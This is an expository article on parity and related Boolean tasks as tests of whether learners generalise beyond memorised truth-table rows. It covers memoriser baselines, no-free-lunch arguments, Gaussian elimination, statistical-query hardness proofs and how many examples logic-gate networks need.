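# Parity and related logic tasks as tests of generalisation: rule, lookup table or shortcut

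## The parity task and the ways to fit it

The parity task, also called the even-odd task, is to decide whether a string of bits (zeros and ones) contains an odd number of ones. The answer is 1 for 1011, which has three ones, and 0 for 1001, which has two. The rule can be stated in one line and works for strings of any length, but a learner can also get a particular set of strings right without learning the rule, most simply by memorising the answers. To tell these cases apart, machine learning researchers give a learner the answers for some of the possible strings and test it on the rest.

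Parity became prominent in the field because of a negative result. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that an early learning machine, which adds up weighted signals from many small units, can compute parity on n bits only if at least one unit examines all n inputs. The lecture notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* call this the most important theorem in the book. In *Learning Internal Representations*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) gave a network with a single intermediate unit that computes two-bit parity, and Fahlman, in *XOR*, described the two-bit case as the most popular learning benchmark in the then-recent literature.

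### Truth tables and a family of tasks

A truth table lists every possible input with its correct output. The table for a function of n bits has 2^n rows, which is 8 for three bits, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. Each way of filling in the output column defines a Boolean function, so there are 256 functions of three bits. Parity is one of them, and its output is 1 in exactly half of the rows.

A few related tasks appear alongside parity in the experiments:

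| Task | What the output must be | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parity (even-odd) | 1 if the number of ones is odd, otherwise 0 | 110 → 0; 111 → 1 |
| Bitwise AND | the AND of two strings, position by position | 110 and 011 → 010 |
| Bitwise XOR | the XOR of two strings, position by position | 110 and 011 → 101 |
| Mapping | a string with as many ones as the input, in any order | 011 → 011, 101 or 110 |
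| Full adder | the sum of three bits, as a sum bit and a carry bit | 1 + 1 + 0 → sum 0, carry 1 |

AND outputs 1 only when both of its bits are 1. XOR, short for exclusive or, outputs 1 when its two bits differ, so the XOR of two bits is their parity. The parity of a longer string is the XOR of its first two bits, XORed with the third bit, and so on to the end of the string. Bitwise XOR uses the same operation but is much easier than parity, because each output bit depends only on the two input bits at its position, however long the strings are.

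A full adder is a circuit that adds one column of binary digits, taking two bits and a carry from the previous column. Its sum bit is the three-bit parity of the inputs, and its carry bit is 1 whenever at least two inputs are 1. *Emergent Criticality Through Adaptive Information Processing in Boolean Networks* (Goudarzi, Teuscher and colleagues, 2011) used the full adder and parity on three-bit inputs, along with a very easy task that inverts the third bit, and ranked parity as the hardest. The ranking is based on how far the relationship between inputs and outputs can be broken into smaller pieces. The full adder ranks as easier than parity, even though one of its two outputs is parity, because the carry bit breaks down well, since any single input matches it in six of the eight rows of the truth table.

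The mapping task comes from *Learning, Generalization, and Functional Entropy in Random Automata Networks* (Goudarzi, Teuscher and colleagues, 2013). The definition there has "l-bits", apparently meaning ones. Many truth tables satisfy it, including one that copies the input unchanged. The paper scores each network against an expected output but does not specify which of the acceptable strings that is, so results on this task need more care than results on parity, where every input has one right answer.

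### Training on part of the table

The learner receives a fraction s of the rows. At n = 5 and s = 0.5, it trains on 16 of the 32 rows and is tested on the other 16.

People originally used the benchmark differently. Fahlman, in *Parity*, describes the usual procedure as training until the network gives the correct output for all 2^N input cases, and reports the results as training times. In one set of measurements by Tesauro and Janssens, the average rose from 95 presentations of a pattern at two bits to 500,000 at eight. Thornton (1995), in *Parity*, objected that researchers who put the entire table into the training data had not tested generalisation. Thornton guessed that they did so because most of them had worked with two or three inputs, where holding back even a single case "seems absurd".

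Studies that do withhold rows differ in how they draw the sample. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) draws rows independently, so the same row can appear twice; 32 draws from a 32-row table reach only about 64% of the distinct rows on average. In 2011 Goudarzi and colleagues ran an evolutionary search for 30,000 generations and drew a fresh sample of T rows out of eight in each generation. At T = 4 each network was tested on four rows at a time, but selection over the whole run used all eight, so a good final score is weak evidence about performance on unseen rows.

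In recent work, the withheld part is often very large. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, train image generators on 36-bit patterns in which every group of bits must contain an even number of ones. With groups of three, about 16.8 million patterns obey the rule, and a typical training set holds 4,096 of them. They chose parity because natural images allow no exact check of whether a model has learned the true distribution. With parity, they know every valid pattern and every training example, so they can count how many generated patterns obey the rule, how many of those are new, and how many are copies. A generator that sampled evenly from all valid patterns would reproduce a training example about once in 4,096 attempts, which provides a baseline for the copying rate.

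### The rule, a stored table, or an easier rule

Learners that get every training row right can still behave quite differently on other rows. Suppose a learner receives four rows of three-bit parity: 000 → 0, 001 → 1, 110 → 0 and 111 → 1. It might compute parity. It might store the four answers and guess at random on any other input. Or it might copy the last bit, which happens to be correct in all four cases.

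| Input | Parity | In training? | Stored table | Copy the last bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | no | coin flip | 0 |
| 011 | 0 | no | coin flip | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | no | coin flip | 0 |
| 101 | 0 | no | coin flip | 1 |

On the four withheld rows, parity scores four out of four, the stored table scores two on average, and copying the last bit scores zero. A score well below chance therefore suggests an easier rule, while a score near chance suggests storage. With three bits, six of the 70 ways to choose four rows from eight permit a perfect fit by copying or inverting one input bit, so samples that allow this mistake are not very rare.

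Ghoukasian and Kratsios use the word *completion* for any full truth table that agrees with the rows in the sample and takes arbitrary values on the others. Four missing rows leave 2^4 = 16 completions, including parity, copying the last bit and every possible outcome of the coin flips. All 16 fit the training data equally well, so which one is learned must depend on the learner. Ghoukasian and Kratsios motivate their training method with growing evidence that networks trained in the standard way can fit their data, or exploit statistical shortcuts, without recovering the underlying rule. "Shortcut" is a convenient word for both failures, the stored table and the easier rule.

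The distinction between a rule and a lookup table is less sharp than the example suggests, because a table that ignores part of the input is already a kind of rule. Thornton ran ID3, an algorithm that builds a decision tree by repeatedly splitting the cases on the most predictive variable, on a 16-row puzzle equivalent to parity-like addition. When trained on all 16 rows, the tree had one leaf per row, which made it a lookup table in tree form. Thornton then withheld four rows. The new tree still had one leaf for each of the 12 training rows, but four of the leaves now tested only two of the three variables, and each of those four also covered one withheld row. The tree gave the wrong answer on all four withheld rows.

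### One node that lists every case

Much of the older work on these tasks used Boolean networks. Each node holds a 0 or a 1 and computes its next value from a small lookup table over its incoming connections. A node with k incoming connections has a table of 2^k entries.

If one node receives a connection from every input bit, its table has an entry for every possible string, so it can hold the whole truth table of parity without any counting. Goudarzi and colleagues pointed this out in 2013, called such solutions trivial, and trained on a subset of the patterns because they wanted networks that generalise. The trivial solution is still possible when the average number of connections is low, because they place connections at random and some nodes get more than the average.

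The alternative is a chain of two-input XOR gates, each with a table of four entries. A string of n bits needs n − 1 gates, so the chain needs 4(n − 1) entries against 2^n for the single node:

| Input bits n | XOR chain, 4(n − 1) | Single node, 2^n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 16 |
| 5 | 16 | 32 |
| 7 | 24 | 128 |
| 10 | 36 | 1,024 |

At three bits, the chain and the lookup table need the same number of entries. If connections are counted too, the chain is slightly larger, at 12 items against 11. Limiting the network's size, or relying on a search to find smaller solutions, therefore does almost nothing to favour the chain on a three-bit task. At five bits the chain needs half as many entries as the table, and at ten bits the table needs 28 times as many as the chain.

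Once both are complete, the node and the chain give identical outputs on every input, so no test of their answers can distinguish them. Training on only some of the strings affects them differently. In the single node, each entry is used for exactly one string. If training covers 16 of the 32 five-bit strings, the other 16 entries never affect the training score and keep whatever values they have. In the chain, each entry is used for eight of the 32 strings. A random half of the strings leaves any given entry unused only about once in 800 samples, so training uses nearly all the entries used by the test strings. This explains why the chain generalises to the remaining strings if training finds it, though training may not find it.

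In *Learning and Memorization*, Chatterjee (2018) shows that how well a network of lookup tables generalises can depend heavily on the size of the tables. He trained a layered network of them to separate handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, filling in each table with the most common answer for each pattern it received. With 12 inputs per table, the network reached 99% accuracy in training and 90% on new images. With 16 inputs, it reached 100% in training but only 66% on new images. Chatterjee calls all of this memorisation. A narrower definition is useful for parity, in which memorisation means fitting the training rows in a way that does not reliably predict the other rows. The network with 90% accuracy on new images did not memorise in this narrower sense.

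Whether the rule takes less memory to store than a lookup table depends on the parts used to build it. Minsky and Papert (1968), in *Linear Separation and Learning*, a chapter of *Perceptrons* that they also issued as a memo, note that the coefficients a perceptron needs for parity may take up much more memory than a plain list of the accepted strings. With XOR gates, the rule is compact because each gate computes the parity of its own inputs.

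### Scores and the memoriser's baseline

*Held-out accuracy* is the share of correct answers on rows absent from training. It is the most direct measure of generalisation, but much of the literature reports other measures. One is the *whole-table score*, the share of correct answers over all rows, including training rows. Goudarzi and colleagues call it the generalisation score in both of their papers, and the "truth-table error" of Ghoukasian and Kratsios is one minus this score.

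The whole-table score gives credit for storage, so it needs a baseline. Take a memoriser: a learner that stores every training row and flips a coin for the rest. Chatterjee gives a small worked case in which seven examples cover four of the eight three-bit patterns, and the lookup table assigns a random bit to each of the other four. In general the memoriser is right on the fraction s that it stored and right on half of the remaining fraction 1 − s, so with consistent training answers its expected score is

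s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2.

A network that memorises a fraction s of the truth table and guesses the remaining rows at random gets, on average, (1 + s)/2 of the whole table right, which is 0.75 at s = 0.5 and 0.9 at s = 0.8. A score of 90% on the whole table after training on 80% of it therefore shows no generalisation. If a network fits its training rows perfectly and scores g on the whole table, its held-out accuracy is h = (g − s)/(1 − s).

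The memoriser's score also varies a good deal by chance when the table is small. At s = 0.5 its standard deviation is about 0.13 for three bits, 0.06 for five and 0.01 for ten. A single three-bit run that scores 0.875 is only one standard deviation above the baseline.

The formula assumes that guesses are right half the time, which holds for parity because half of its rows have output 1. The assumption fails for tasks such as bitwise AND, where each output bit is 0 in three-quarters of the rows. A memoriser that answers 0 whenever it has no stored entry would have an expected accuracy of 0.875 per output bit at s = 0.5, without having learned AND.

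Instead of flipping a coin, a memoriser can give an unseen string the answer stored for the most similar one. Minsky and Papert show that on parity this does worse than guessing, because changing one bit of a string always changes its parity, so a neighbour one bit away always has the opposite answer. If a fraction q of the n-bit strings is unseen, they put the error over the whole table at no less than q(1 − q^n). For five bits and q = 0.5 that is about 0.48, which means the learner gets nearly every unseen string wrong. Its whole-table score is roughly 0.52, compared with 0.75 for the coin flipper, although both only store the same 16 rows.

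The *learning probability* is the strictest of the common measures. It is the share of runs with a perfect fit to the training rows that also get every row of the table right. Goudarzi and colleagues take the measure from 1987 work by Patarnello and Carnevali, but they prefer average scores because the learning probability counts a network that gets 90% of the table right as a failure. They argue that it describes the training process better than it describes any particular network.

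A memoriser can still guess the withheld rows correctly by luck. If it must guess u rows, it gets them all right with probability 1/2^u. When half of a five-bit table is withheld, u is 16 and the chance is 1 in 65,536, so even a modest learning probability would be strong evidence against memorisation with random guessing. The chance rises to 1 in 16 when half of a three-bit table is withheld, and to 1 in 2 when only one row is withheld, whatever the number of bits. At s = 1 the learning probability is 1 by definition, however the network has fitted the table.

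## What proofs say about a partly seen truth table

Each of the 2^n rows of a truth table can hold either output, so there are 2^(2^n) Boolean functions of n bits. That makes 256 functions of three bits, 65,536 of four and about 4.3 billion of five. Each row a learner sees halves the number of functions that still fit, so 2^u functions remain when u rows are unseen.

### Why a learner without preferences scores at chance

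In the earlier example a learner saw four of the eight rows of three-bit parity, which left 16 completions. Suppose it now settles on some set of answers for the four unseen rows. Whichever answers it chooses, the 16 completions spread around them in the same way:

| Unseen rows on which the completion agrees with the learner | Number of completions |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 |
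| 0 | 1 |

On average, a completion gets two of the four unseen rows right. If the target is parity and the learner picks a completion at random, its expected held-out accuracy is therefore 50%. By the same count, any learner averages 50% if each of the 16 completions is equally likely to be the true table. This is the no-free-lunch theorem, which Wolpert and Schaffer published in several versions in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) works through a version with six of the eight rows seen. Of the four possible completions, the learner gets both unseen rows right in one, one row right in two, and neither right in the last.

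More generally, suppose a learner chooses completion c with probability p(c), and let a(c) be the share of unseen rows on which c matches the true table. The learner's expected held-out accuracy is the sum of p(c) × a(c) over all completions. If all completions are equally likely, this sum is one half, so a learner must favour parity or tables close to it to have a higher expected score on parity. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives a general form of this result, in which generalisation depends on how well the learner is aligned with the functions that actually occur.

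Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the occasional reading of the theorem that all learning methods are equally good, because giving every completion equal weight assumes that seen rows carry no information about unseen ones. They defend the weaker claim that any method working from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well. Every such method therefore needs an *inductive bias*, a preference among completions that the data did not supply. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue that a preference for simple functions could work for all the interesting problems.

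In parity experiments, the researcher chooses the target instead of drawing it at random, so no-free-lunch reasoning gives no grounds for expecting 50% held-out accuracy. It does imply a trade-off between parity and a reversed table, which matches parity on the training rows and has the opposite answer on every other row. Both targets produce the same training data, so a learner with held-out accuracy h on parity must have held-out accuracy 1 − h on the reversed table. A network that generalises perfectly on parity would therefore get every unseen row of the reversed table wrong, which researchers would not consider a fault.

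### Statistical neutrality

Parity is difficult for any learner that builds its answer from partial evidence. If some bits are fixed and at least one is free, half of the ways to fill in the free bits give an odd number of ones. The fixed bits therefore give no information about the answer, even when only one bit is free.

Thornton calls a problem with this property *statistically neutral*, and lists the frequencies for three-bit parity: if any one input bit is fixed at either value, each output occurs in exactly half of the remaining rows. The class also includes rules that add up the inputs modulo the number of possible outputs, provided the number of values each input can take is a multiple of the number of outputs. The complete table for the puzzle that the decision-tree algorithm ID3 failed to solve is also statistically neutral, although a human reader finds the rule fairly obvious.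 Its rows have the form "person, consumes, heat: yes" or "computer, dislikes, electricity: no".

Neutrality has an exact consequence for easier rules. Any rule that ignores at least one input bit agrees with parity on exactly half of the whole table. If it agrees on more than half of the training rows, it must agree on fewer than half of the unseen rows to compensate. For a rule that ignores a bit and fits all the training rows, the held-out accuracy is

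(1 − 2s)/(2 − 2s),

where s is the fraction of the table in training. That is one third at s = 0.25 and zero at s = 0.5, which is why copying the last bit scored zero in the earlier example. Above s = 0.5 no such rule can fit the training rows at all.

Rules of this kind are common in small tests but rare in larger ones. A rule can ignore a given bit and still fit the training set only if no two training rows differ in that bit alone. When half of the rows are drawn at random, this condition holds for 16 of the 70 possible samples at three bits, but for only about one in 9,000 at five bits. A five-bit score far below chance therefore usually needs another explanation.

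Similarly, withholding rows from a neutral table creates correlations. When Thornton removed four of the puzzle's 16 rows, the output frequencies for each value of the third variable moved from one half to one third and two thirds. ID3 built its tree on these differences, which is why it got the missing rows wrong. Thornton adds that no incomplete part of a neutral table can be neutral. That is true for statistics on all but one of the bits, but single-bit statistics can stay neutral. For example, in the eight rows of four-bit parity whose first two bits match, the output is still evenly split for each value of every bit.

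In parity, any excess of one answer among the training rows comes with an equal excess of the opposite answer among the unseen rows, so a learner that relies on such excesses does worse than one that ignores them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes tests on finite tables as free of distribution shift because the test rows are the missing entries. This is right about how the rows are chosen, since every row has the same chance of selection, but it doesn't account for the opposite excesses in parity.

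### One missing row

The effect is easiest to see with a single row held out. Take four-bit parity and withhold 1111, whose correct answer is 0. The table below counts the remaining rows that match 1111 on a chosen set of bits:

| Bits that must match 1111 | Rows left | Rows with the wrong answer, 1 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| one | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| two | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| three | 1 | 1 | 100% |

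The overall majority, the single-bit statistics and the two-bit statistics all favour the wrong answer. So do the missing row's four nearest neighbours, 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110, which all have the answer 1. The evidence for the wrong answer gets stronger as the learner requires a closer match. A learner that relies on similarity therefore does worse than a coin flip on the missing row, even after seeing fifteen of the sixteen rows.

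Thornton ran this test with backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how to adjust each weight in a neural network. The networks had between 3 and 80 hidden units (those between input and output), and each size had 20 runs that fitted the 15 training rows. Error on the missing row was worse than chance. Thornton took this as support for the view that backpropagation relies mainly on correlations between inputs and outputs. But with one row missing, a tendency to give similar inputs similar outputs would lead to the same wrong answer, so the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

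### Tasks in which a few bits decide each answer

None of this applies to bitwise AND. With two three-bit strings as input, the truth table has 64 rows. Each output bit depends on two input bits, and each of their four possible combinations appears in 16 rows. If training covers a random half of the table, the chance that it misses a particular combination entirely is about one in a million. A learner that has found the right pair of bits has therefore almost certainly seen every combination of them that appears in the test rows.

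Neighbours are informative too. The next table gives the number of single-bit changes, out of six, that leave a given output bit as it was:

| Task on six input bits | Input bits behind each output bit | Changes that leave it the same, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 6 | 0 |
| Bitwise XOR | 2 | 4 |
| Bitwise AND | 2 | 5 |
| Mapping, by copying the input | 1 | 5 |

In bitwise AND, a single input bit can help predict an output bit, because the output is 0 whenever either relevant bit is 0. In bitwise XOR, each output bit is the parity of two input bits, so neither bit helps on its own, but there are only 15 pairs of input bits to try. A learner that handles bitwise XOR but fails on parity over more bits may therefore be limited by how many bits it can combine.

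The mapping task looks easy in the table only because copying is an acceptable solution. For three-bit strings, 729 complete tables satisfy the task's definition. Only six of them, including copying, reorder the bits the same way in all eight rows. If a researcher scored a network against one of the other 723, the training rows might give very little information about the rest, and a low score would be due as much to the choice of table as to the network.

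### What a few rows determine when the rule is a parity

There are far fewer possible completions if the learner knows what kind of rule to look for. If it knows that the output is the parity of some subset of four input bits, but not which subset, only 2^4 = 16 of the 65,536 possible functions remain as candidates. When only k of the n bits matter, and k is small, researchers call the problem sparse parity or k-parity.

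Each training row now gives an equation. Let c1 be 1 if the first bit counts towards the answer and 0 otherwise, and define c2, c3 and c4 the same way. All sums are modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0.

| Row | Answer | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 | c1 + c2 = 1 |
| 0110 | 1 | c2 + c3 = 1 |
| 0111 | 1 | c2 + c3 + c4 = 1 |
| 1110 | 0 | c1 + c2 + c3 = 0 |

Adding the equations for 0110 and 0111 gives c4 = 0. Adding those for 1100 and 1110 gives c3 = 1. The equation for 0110 then gives c2 = 0, and the one for 1100 gives c1 = 1. The rule is the XOR of the first and third bits. The twelve unseen rows can be filled in 4,096 ways, but only one of them makes the whole table the parity of a subset of the bits.

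This procedure is Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous linear equations. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains that parity-labelled examples always give a consistent system, so elimination finds a fitting parity in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n. For 50 bits it takes on the order of 50³ = 125,000 steps, even though the bits have about 10^15 subsets.

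The rows have to be independent, meaning that no row is the XOR of others. The four rows in the earlier three-bit example, 000, 001, 110 and 111, fail this condition. The first gives the empty equation 0 = 0, and the last is the XOR of the middle two. The remaining equations allow both full parity and copying the last bit, so even a learner that considered only parities could not choose between them. Adding the row 010 would show which one is correct. At three bits, seven of the 70 possible four-row samples leave more than one parity possible. At five bits, with 16 rows in training, only 31 of about 601 million samples do. If rows are drawn at random with repetition allowed, identifying a parity on n bits takes on average between one and two rows more than n.

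Sparse parity can need even fewer examples. If the rule depends on three bits out of 50, there are 19,600 candidate sets of bits. A wrong candidate agrees with the true rule on half of all inputs, so each random example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates. After 21 examples, the chance that any wrong candidate remains is below 1%. The simplest way to find the right one is to check all 19,600 candidates against the examples.

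Gaussian elimination also depends on correct training labels. A single wrong label can make the equations inconsistent or lead to the wrong subset. When label errors are random, *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* gives an algorithm that is only slightly faster than exponential. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty of the noisy problem as a foundational assumption in cryptography. The truth-table tests here use correct labels, so neither result limits them.

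### Learners that work from averages

Neural networks are normally trained by gradient descent rather than by solving equations. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces the loss, a measure of error. It usually computes this direction by averaging over many examples, which loses information about the individual rows that elimination requires.

Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, made the distinction precise. In the statistical-query model, a learner never sees an example. It asks what fraction of all examples have some property of its choosing, and receives an answer that may be off by up to a tolerance α. Kearns proved that no such learner can efficiently learn parities. The theorem has these conditions:

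- The target is the parity of an unknown subset of the n bits, and the learner must cope with all 2^n subsets.
- The learner may ask only polynomially many questions.
- The tolerance may shrink only polynomially as n grows.

The proof works even when all inputs are equally likely and the target is a random subset. It needs no unproved assumption about computation.

The central step bounds how much the true answer to one question depends on the target. Suppose the question is how often the XOR of bits 1 and 3 equals the label. The answer is "always" if the target is that XOR and "half the time" if it is any other parity, even one that differs by a single bit. Kearns showed that something similar holds for every possible question, with the variance of the answer across the 2^n targets being at most 1/2^(n+2). The learner could therefore receive the same average reply whatever the target, and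 that reply would be within the tolerance for nearly all targets.

By Chebyshev's inequality, one question about n bits with tolerance α can eliminate at most a fraction 1/(2^(n+2) α²) of the targets. With 50 bits and a tolerance of 0.001, a million questions eliminate at most about 0.02% of them. With ten bits and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives more than 1, so it sets no limit, and a learner could simply ask about all 1,024 subsets. The theorem concerns growth with n and does not rule out success on the five- and ten-bit tables that many experiments use.

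The obstacle is smaller for sparse parity because the number of candidates is a fixed power of n. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) cites results in which gradient descent learns k-parities from roughly n^(k−1) examples when k is constant. For three bits out of 50, that is about 2,500 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The 21 examples above are already enough to identify the answer, so gradient descent needs most of the 2,500 because of the way it uses examples.

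*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that a gradient is an average of a derivative over examples, so the statistical-query model covers methods that see the gradient only approximately. But the model fits gradient descent loosely in places. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, note that Kearns allows worst-case errors in the replies to queries, while ordinary gradient descent gets exact averages or unbiased estimates. They also cite work by Abbe and Sandon in which a contrived network, trained by stochastic gradient descent, carries out Gaussian elimination. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, cites a proof by Daniely and Malach that networks can learn parities when some inputs are more likely than others.

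### When the target is the full parity

The even-odd task raises a different problem because its target is known in advance to be the parity of all n bits. Such a target is trivial to learn in the statistical-query model, since a learner can output the only candidate without making any queries. Kearns's theorem therefore does not explain why networks struggle with full parity on long inputs.

Shoshani and Shamir prove a separate result for this case. They consider networks with one layer of hidden units, each of which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, or zero if that total is negative. Units of this kind are called ReLUs. Such a network can represent the parity of n bits with n + 1 hidden units, because the answer depends only on the number of ones and the units can combine into a zigzag that goes up and down as the count rises. The theorem is about whether training finds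 those weights, under the following conditions:

- The initial weights come from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution centred on zero.
- Training uses perturbed gradient descent, which adds Gaussian noise at each step with the same variance as the initial weights.
- The loss is the negative of the average product of the network's output and the correct answer, with both answers written as −1 and +1.
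- The average runs over every row of the truth table.
- The parity covers enough bits relative to the logarithm of the network's size and the number of steps.

A perfect network has a loss of −1 and a useless one has a loss of 0. Shoshani and Shamir show that for any single parity that is large enough, training almost certainly leaves the loss exponentially close to 0. This happens because the gradient for a hidden unit depends on the correlation between parity and the set of inputs that activate the unit. With random Gaussian weights and no constant term in the unit, the average squared correlation with full parity is below 6e^(−n/4). The gradient is then so small that the added noise determines how the weights change.

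The constants in the theorem are large. With 100 hidden units, 1,000 training steps and a noise variance of 1, its size condition first holds at about 1,470 bits, so it does not cover inputs of the size used in truth-table experiments. The theorem explains how the difficulty grows, and perhaps hints at why networks already fail at a few dozen bits, but it does not predict failure at that size.

### Initial weights can decide the outcome

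Equal weights behave quite differently from Gaussian ones. If every weight is +1, the sum each hidden unit receives is fixed by the number of ones, which determines the parity. Abbe and colleagues show that it is enough for each weight to be +1 or −1 at random. If the bits are also written as −1 and +1, a unit's sum depends only on how many inputs differ in sign from their weights. Whether that count is odd or even gives the parity of the input, apart from a possible reversal that is the same for every input, so every unit starts with a sum that determines the parity.

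For inputs of n bits, Abbe and colleagues prove that a network with on the order of n⁴ hidden ReLUs gets every input right after one step of gradient descent on the full distribution, training only the output weights. If each unit's output is capped, on the order of n² units are enough. With Gaussian initial weights, however, they prove that noisy gradient descent, using the same kind of loss as in Shoshani and Shamir, stays within an exponentially small margin of 50% accuracy unless the network's size or the number of steps is exponential in n. This result covers full parity and any parity of at least half the bits.

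Learning still works when Gaussian noise is added to the initial +1 and −1 weights, as long as the noise's standard deviation is at most of order 1/n. For the correlation loss, the initial gradients provably become exponentially small once the standard deviation exceeds some constant. What happens between these two bounds is unknown. In experiments with 50-bit inputs, networks with three hidden layers learned to some extent at standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2, but test accuracy fell as the noise increased. Drawing the initial weights from −2, −1, 1 and 2 prevented learning, as did setting a fifth of the +1 and −1 weights to zero.

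In one version of the experiment, the researchers trained networks on a fixed dataset until the training loss fell to 0.01, then tested them on separate inputs. Networks with the same architecture could all fit the training data, but their accuracy on new inputs depended on their initial weights. The data allowed many completions of the truth table, and the initial weights influenced which one training reached.

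Success from initial weights of +1 and −1 is weaker evidence than it appears that a network discovered the rule, because weights of equal size build in the assumption that every bit matters equally. That assumption is most of what there is to know about full parity. Such weights do not help in the same way when the relevant subset of bits is unknown. Abbe and colleagues cite a proof that, for any initial weights that treat the input positions alike, large-batch training with limited gradient precision fails whenever the numbers of relevant and irrelevant bits both grow with n.

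### Interpreting a failure to learn

A network can fail on parity by not fitting the rows it has seen, or by fitting them and getting the others wrong. The theorems on Gaussian initial weights concern the first failure. They use gradients averaged over the entire truth table, so they describe a network that cannot start learning even with every answer available. A network trained on part of a small table can often fit every training row by memorising it. Its errors on the remaining rows then depend on which completion of the table it learned, and explaining them does not require a theorem about vanishing gradients.

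Such errors do not show that the network cannot represent parity, since n + 1 hidden ReLUs are enough. The training rows may also have contained enough information. Any n independent rows identify the rule for a learner that considers only parities, so running Gaussian elimination on the training rows will show whether they determine it. If they do, the failure comes from the learner's bias towards other completions of the table, or from a training procedure that could not reach the right one. Repeating the run from different initial weights helps to separate these possibilities, though a few failed repeats would not rule out a starting point that works.

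A network that learns five-bit parity by ordinary gradient descent with 16 rows unseen has favoured parity over the 65,535 other ways to fill in those rows. It has not overcome a proven barrier, because neither Kearns's theorem nor the results on fixed parities rule out such learning.

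## Logic-gate networks of different sizes

A network with few gates can compute only a small share of the possible Boolean functions, so its size rules out many ways of completing the truth table before training starts. In *Learning networks of neurons with Boolean logic* (1987), Patarnello and Carnevali reported an early example of a gate network generalising from very little data. Their network was feedforward (signals never loop back), with 16 input bits, 8 output bits and 160 two-input gates. They trained it on 224 of the 65,536 possible inputs, about 0.3%, and it generalised completely.

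They trained the network by simulated annealing, which makes random changes and keeps those that reduce errors on the training examples. It also keeps some changes that increase errors, but less often as the run goes on, which helps it escape poor solutions early in the run. In *Self-organizing boolean networks for speech recognition*, Patarnello and Scarei (1989) applied annealed networks of two-input gates to a simple speech-sound recognition task and reported high accuracy.

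Anshelevich, Amirikian and colleagues (1989), in *On the Ability of Neural Networks to Perform Generalization by Induction*, thought the 1987 result was probably the record at the time. They give the network's sizes but not its task. Sixteen inputs and eight outputs would suit an operation on two eight-bit numbers, such as addition without the final carry. The task can't have been parity, which has only one output bit.

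### How many examples a network needs

Anshelevich and colleagues explained the small number of examples by counting functions. Suppose a network can compute N different functions, depending on how training sets it, and the target is one of them. Each example reveals n_out output bits. If a wrong function has an even chance of matching each bit, one example leaves about N/2^(n_out) functions, and m examples leave about N/2^(m × n_out). Only one function is left when m reaches

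m* = log2(N) / n_out.

The value of m* agrees with known results in two cases. A one-output network that can compute every function of n bits has N = 2^(2^n), so m* is 2^n and the network needs the whole truth table, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. A learner that considers only parities has N = 2^n, so m* is n, the number of independent rows that Gaussian elimination needs.

Anshelevich and colleagues counted the ways to wire the 1987 network. Each of its 160 gates takes its two inputs from the input bits or from earlier gates, which allows about 2^2033 wirings. Dividing 2,033 by the eight output bits gives 254 examples, compared with the 224 that Patarnello and Carnevali used. Anshelevich and colleagues describe this as agreement to within 10%, but the gap is closer to 12%.

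The match is partly luck, because the count is rough and could be too low or too high. It ignores the type of each gate. If training could also choose among all 16 functions of two bits, each gate would add four bits to the count, and the estimate would rise to 334 examples. The count also includes many wirings that compute the same function, which raises the estimate. For instance, swapping the two inputs of an AND gate changes the wiring but not the function. Anshelevich and colleagues knew that they were not correcting for such duplicates.

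Their biggest assumption is that all N functions are equally likely. In the more general form of their argument, the information required is −log2(P) bits, where P is the probability that an untrained network already computes the target. They set P = 1/N because they have no better estimate, although randomly set networks compute some functions far more often than others. They also assume that the network can compute the target and that an output bit is right by chance half the time. They call the result a rough estimate that rests on strong assumptions.

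The half-chance assumption matters most for functions that are nearly right. A function that is wrong on 1% of inputs has a 58% chance of fitting 54 random examples. Beyond m*, a learner has probably eliminated the functions unrelated to the target, but it may still end up with one that is slightly wrong.

### Bitwise XOR with spare hidden units

Anshelevich and colleagues tested the formula on bitwise XOR, using a network with one hidden layer. They restricted the weights and thresholds so that each hidden unit computes the AND of some input bits, any of which may be inverted, and each output computes the OR of some hidden units. Each output bit needs two hidden units, one to detect the input pair 10 and one to detect 01. With n input bits there are n/2 output bits, so the smallest sufficient network has n hidden units.

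They drew a random set of examples, annealed the network until it made no errors on them, and measured its error over the whole truth table. They then repeated this with other random sets and averaged the results. Their formula gives these predictions for the smallest network:

| Input bits | Rows in the table | Predicted examples m* | Share of the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 97% |
| 6 | 64 | 23 | 36% |
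| 8 | 256 | 30 | 12% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 54 | 0.33% |

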